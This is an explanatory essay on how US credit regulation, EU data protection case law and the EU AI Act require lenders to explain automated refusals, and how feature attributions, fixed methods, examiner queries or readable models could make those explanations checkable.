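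Suppose her payment record includes an unpaid debt that belongs to someone else. If the lender names payment record, she may look it up, find the mistake and ask for a new decision, but she probably won't check the record if the lender names income. A lender that wants to avoid the dispute can name income without saying anything false. She can't repeat the calculation, because the averages come from the lender's files.

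The lender could report both factors if there were only two, but with fifty it would have to leave most of them out, and the choice of baseline would affect which ones.

### What US lenders have to disclose

US law lets lenders explain a credit refusal by comparing the applicant with either of two groups. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose their principal reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, as amended in July 2026, describes two ways for a lender with a scoring system to select those reasons. The lender may choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results to either one.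 A lender that follows the commentary in good faith is protected from civil liability.

So the lender in the example could put either factor first. It couldn't leave out a principal reason, but the regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, and the commentary says more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. In a system with fifty factors, a factor that ranks third against the first group might rank tenth against the second.

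An attribution can clearly satisfy these rules when the model is a points system, since both described methods calculate Shapley values. The commentary doesn't directly settle whether SHAP would be acceptable for a neural network, because a neural network has no separate points for each factor. But it requires the reasons to relate only to factors that the system actually scored, so a lender couldn't safely rely on conditional Shapley values, which can credit a feature the model ignores.

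The lender must also disclose the actual reasons even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". If the bank's model had refused someone mainly because of the version of the application form, the bank would have to give that as the reason and couldn't substitute a more plausible one.

Applicants have little chance of checking a lender's explanation. The lender can write "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against them. A regulator could repeat the calculation, but would need the scoring system and the averages as well as the application.

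### What European law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency gave her included a score indicating very good credit standing, and a statement that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

A court in Vienna had to decide what else the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required a scoring agency to disclose to a woman it had scored. The court's expert recommended disclosing her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The agency would also give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check these disclosures. The court asked the EU's highest court whether she was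 entitled to verify the agency's explanation. It warned that the right to information would otherwise be useless, because companies could give incorrect information.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court didn't say that people must be able to verify the explanation themselves. On accuracy, it said only that they can check their personal data under a separate part of the right of access.

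If a company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Under the ruling, that body must weigh the competing interests, but it isn't specifically required to test the explanation.

An attribution might help meet this standard by showing which data counted and how much, but a list of scores doesn't describe a procedure. The court suggested that the Vienna court could instead find it sufficient to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Anyone who can run the model can check such a statement.

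The company would still have some choice over what to tell her. Bordt and colleagues took a dataset of German loan applicants and looked for changes that would reverse a typical black-box model's decision. They found more than 100 such changes for each person. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that an extra €10,000 of income would have been enough for approval, without mentioning that a smaller loan would have been enough too.

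Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds another right to an explanation. It covers decisions an organisation makes by relying on certain high-risk AI systems, including ones used in employment, education and access to credit. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

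It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act's timetable. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions. But the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk under Article 86 until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of systems, and that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had meant to. Enforcement isn't fully in place either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the amendment, reports that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some AI systems.

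The features with the highest attribution scores are obvious candidates for the "main elements", but Article 86 doesn't specify how to identify those elements or what to compare the applicant with. An attribution wouldn't explain the system's role, such as whether a loan officer could overrule it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 doesn't give them access to the model, so they would need someone else to check what the lender told them.

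### Fixing the method in advance

One remedy is to choose the explainer, its settings and the baseline before anyone applies. An examiner with the model and the reference data could then repeat the calculation and show that a reported score was wrong. For LIME and other methods that use random sampling, the rules would also have to fix the random seed or state how much variation is acceptable.

Bordt and colleagues argue that there is no objective reason to prefer one explainer to another. That matters less if the purpose of requiring a particular explainer is to stop lenders from choosing case by case. A tax authority can require every firm to write off a van over the same number of years without knowing how quickly vans lose value. The rule can also be chosen to suit the explanation's purpose. An applicant who wants to succeed next time is probably better compared with people who barely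 passed, because she has to reach their total.

It matters who makes the rule for choosing the comparison. In the points example, switching from people who barely passed to all applicants makes every applicant look 15 points worse on income and 5 points better on payment record. A lender that set its own rule in advance couldn't tailor the reason to each applicant, but it could still choose a comparison that makes income the main reason more often. A regulator would have less motive to do that.

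When the explanation method is fixed, the lender can still choose its model. Bordt and colleagues point out that even an examiner with the source code and training data would find it hard to argue that the lender should have used a different model that predicts equally well.

### Letting an examiner run the model

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations become useless once an examiner can query the model. An examiner of a lender's model, for instance, could submit her own test cases and measure whether it approves equally qualified men and women at the same rate. She would not need explanations from the lender, which has no interest in revealing discrimination.

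This is good advice for auditing a whole system, but too strong as a general claim. A model with hundreds of features allows far too many tests to run them all, and an examiner can use an explanation to decide where to start. A refused applicant also wants to know about her own case, which average approval rates don't show. An examiner could answer her by changing her application and running the model again, or could check an attribution the lender calculated by a fixed method. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to find out which legal requirements an examiner can test in this way.

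The examiner also needs to know that she is querying the model that made the decision. In the Austrian case, the score the agency gave the customer didn't match the assessment that led to the refusal. An examiner could submit old applications and compare the outputs with the decisions on record. A mismatch would show that something was wrong, although a match on old cases wouldn't prove that the models were the same.

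### Using models that applicants can read

Rudin's advice to use readable models instead of explaining black boxes is more attractive when the person explaining has a reason to mislead. Bordt and colleagues expect explanations of readable models to be harder to manipulate, and think much of their own criticism wouldn't apply to them.

Even with a simple model, the main reason for a decision can change with the baseline, as it did in the points system. But a simple model lets the lender disclose the whole calculation, so the applicant doesn't have to rely on the reasons the lender selects. If the lender claimed that its points were a trade secret, an authority or court in the EU would have to decide how much to disclose. A short table of points would also be much easier to understand than the complex formula that the Court of Justice considered inadequate.

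With that table, the applicant could see that she was 25 points short and that 25 more points for either factor would have been enough. Even if the lender had named income as the main reason, she could also ask why she got only 45 points for her payment record, and find the debt that wasn't hers.
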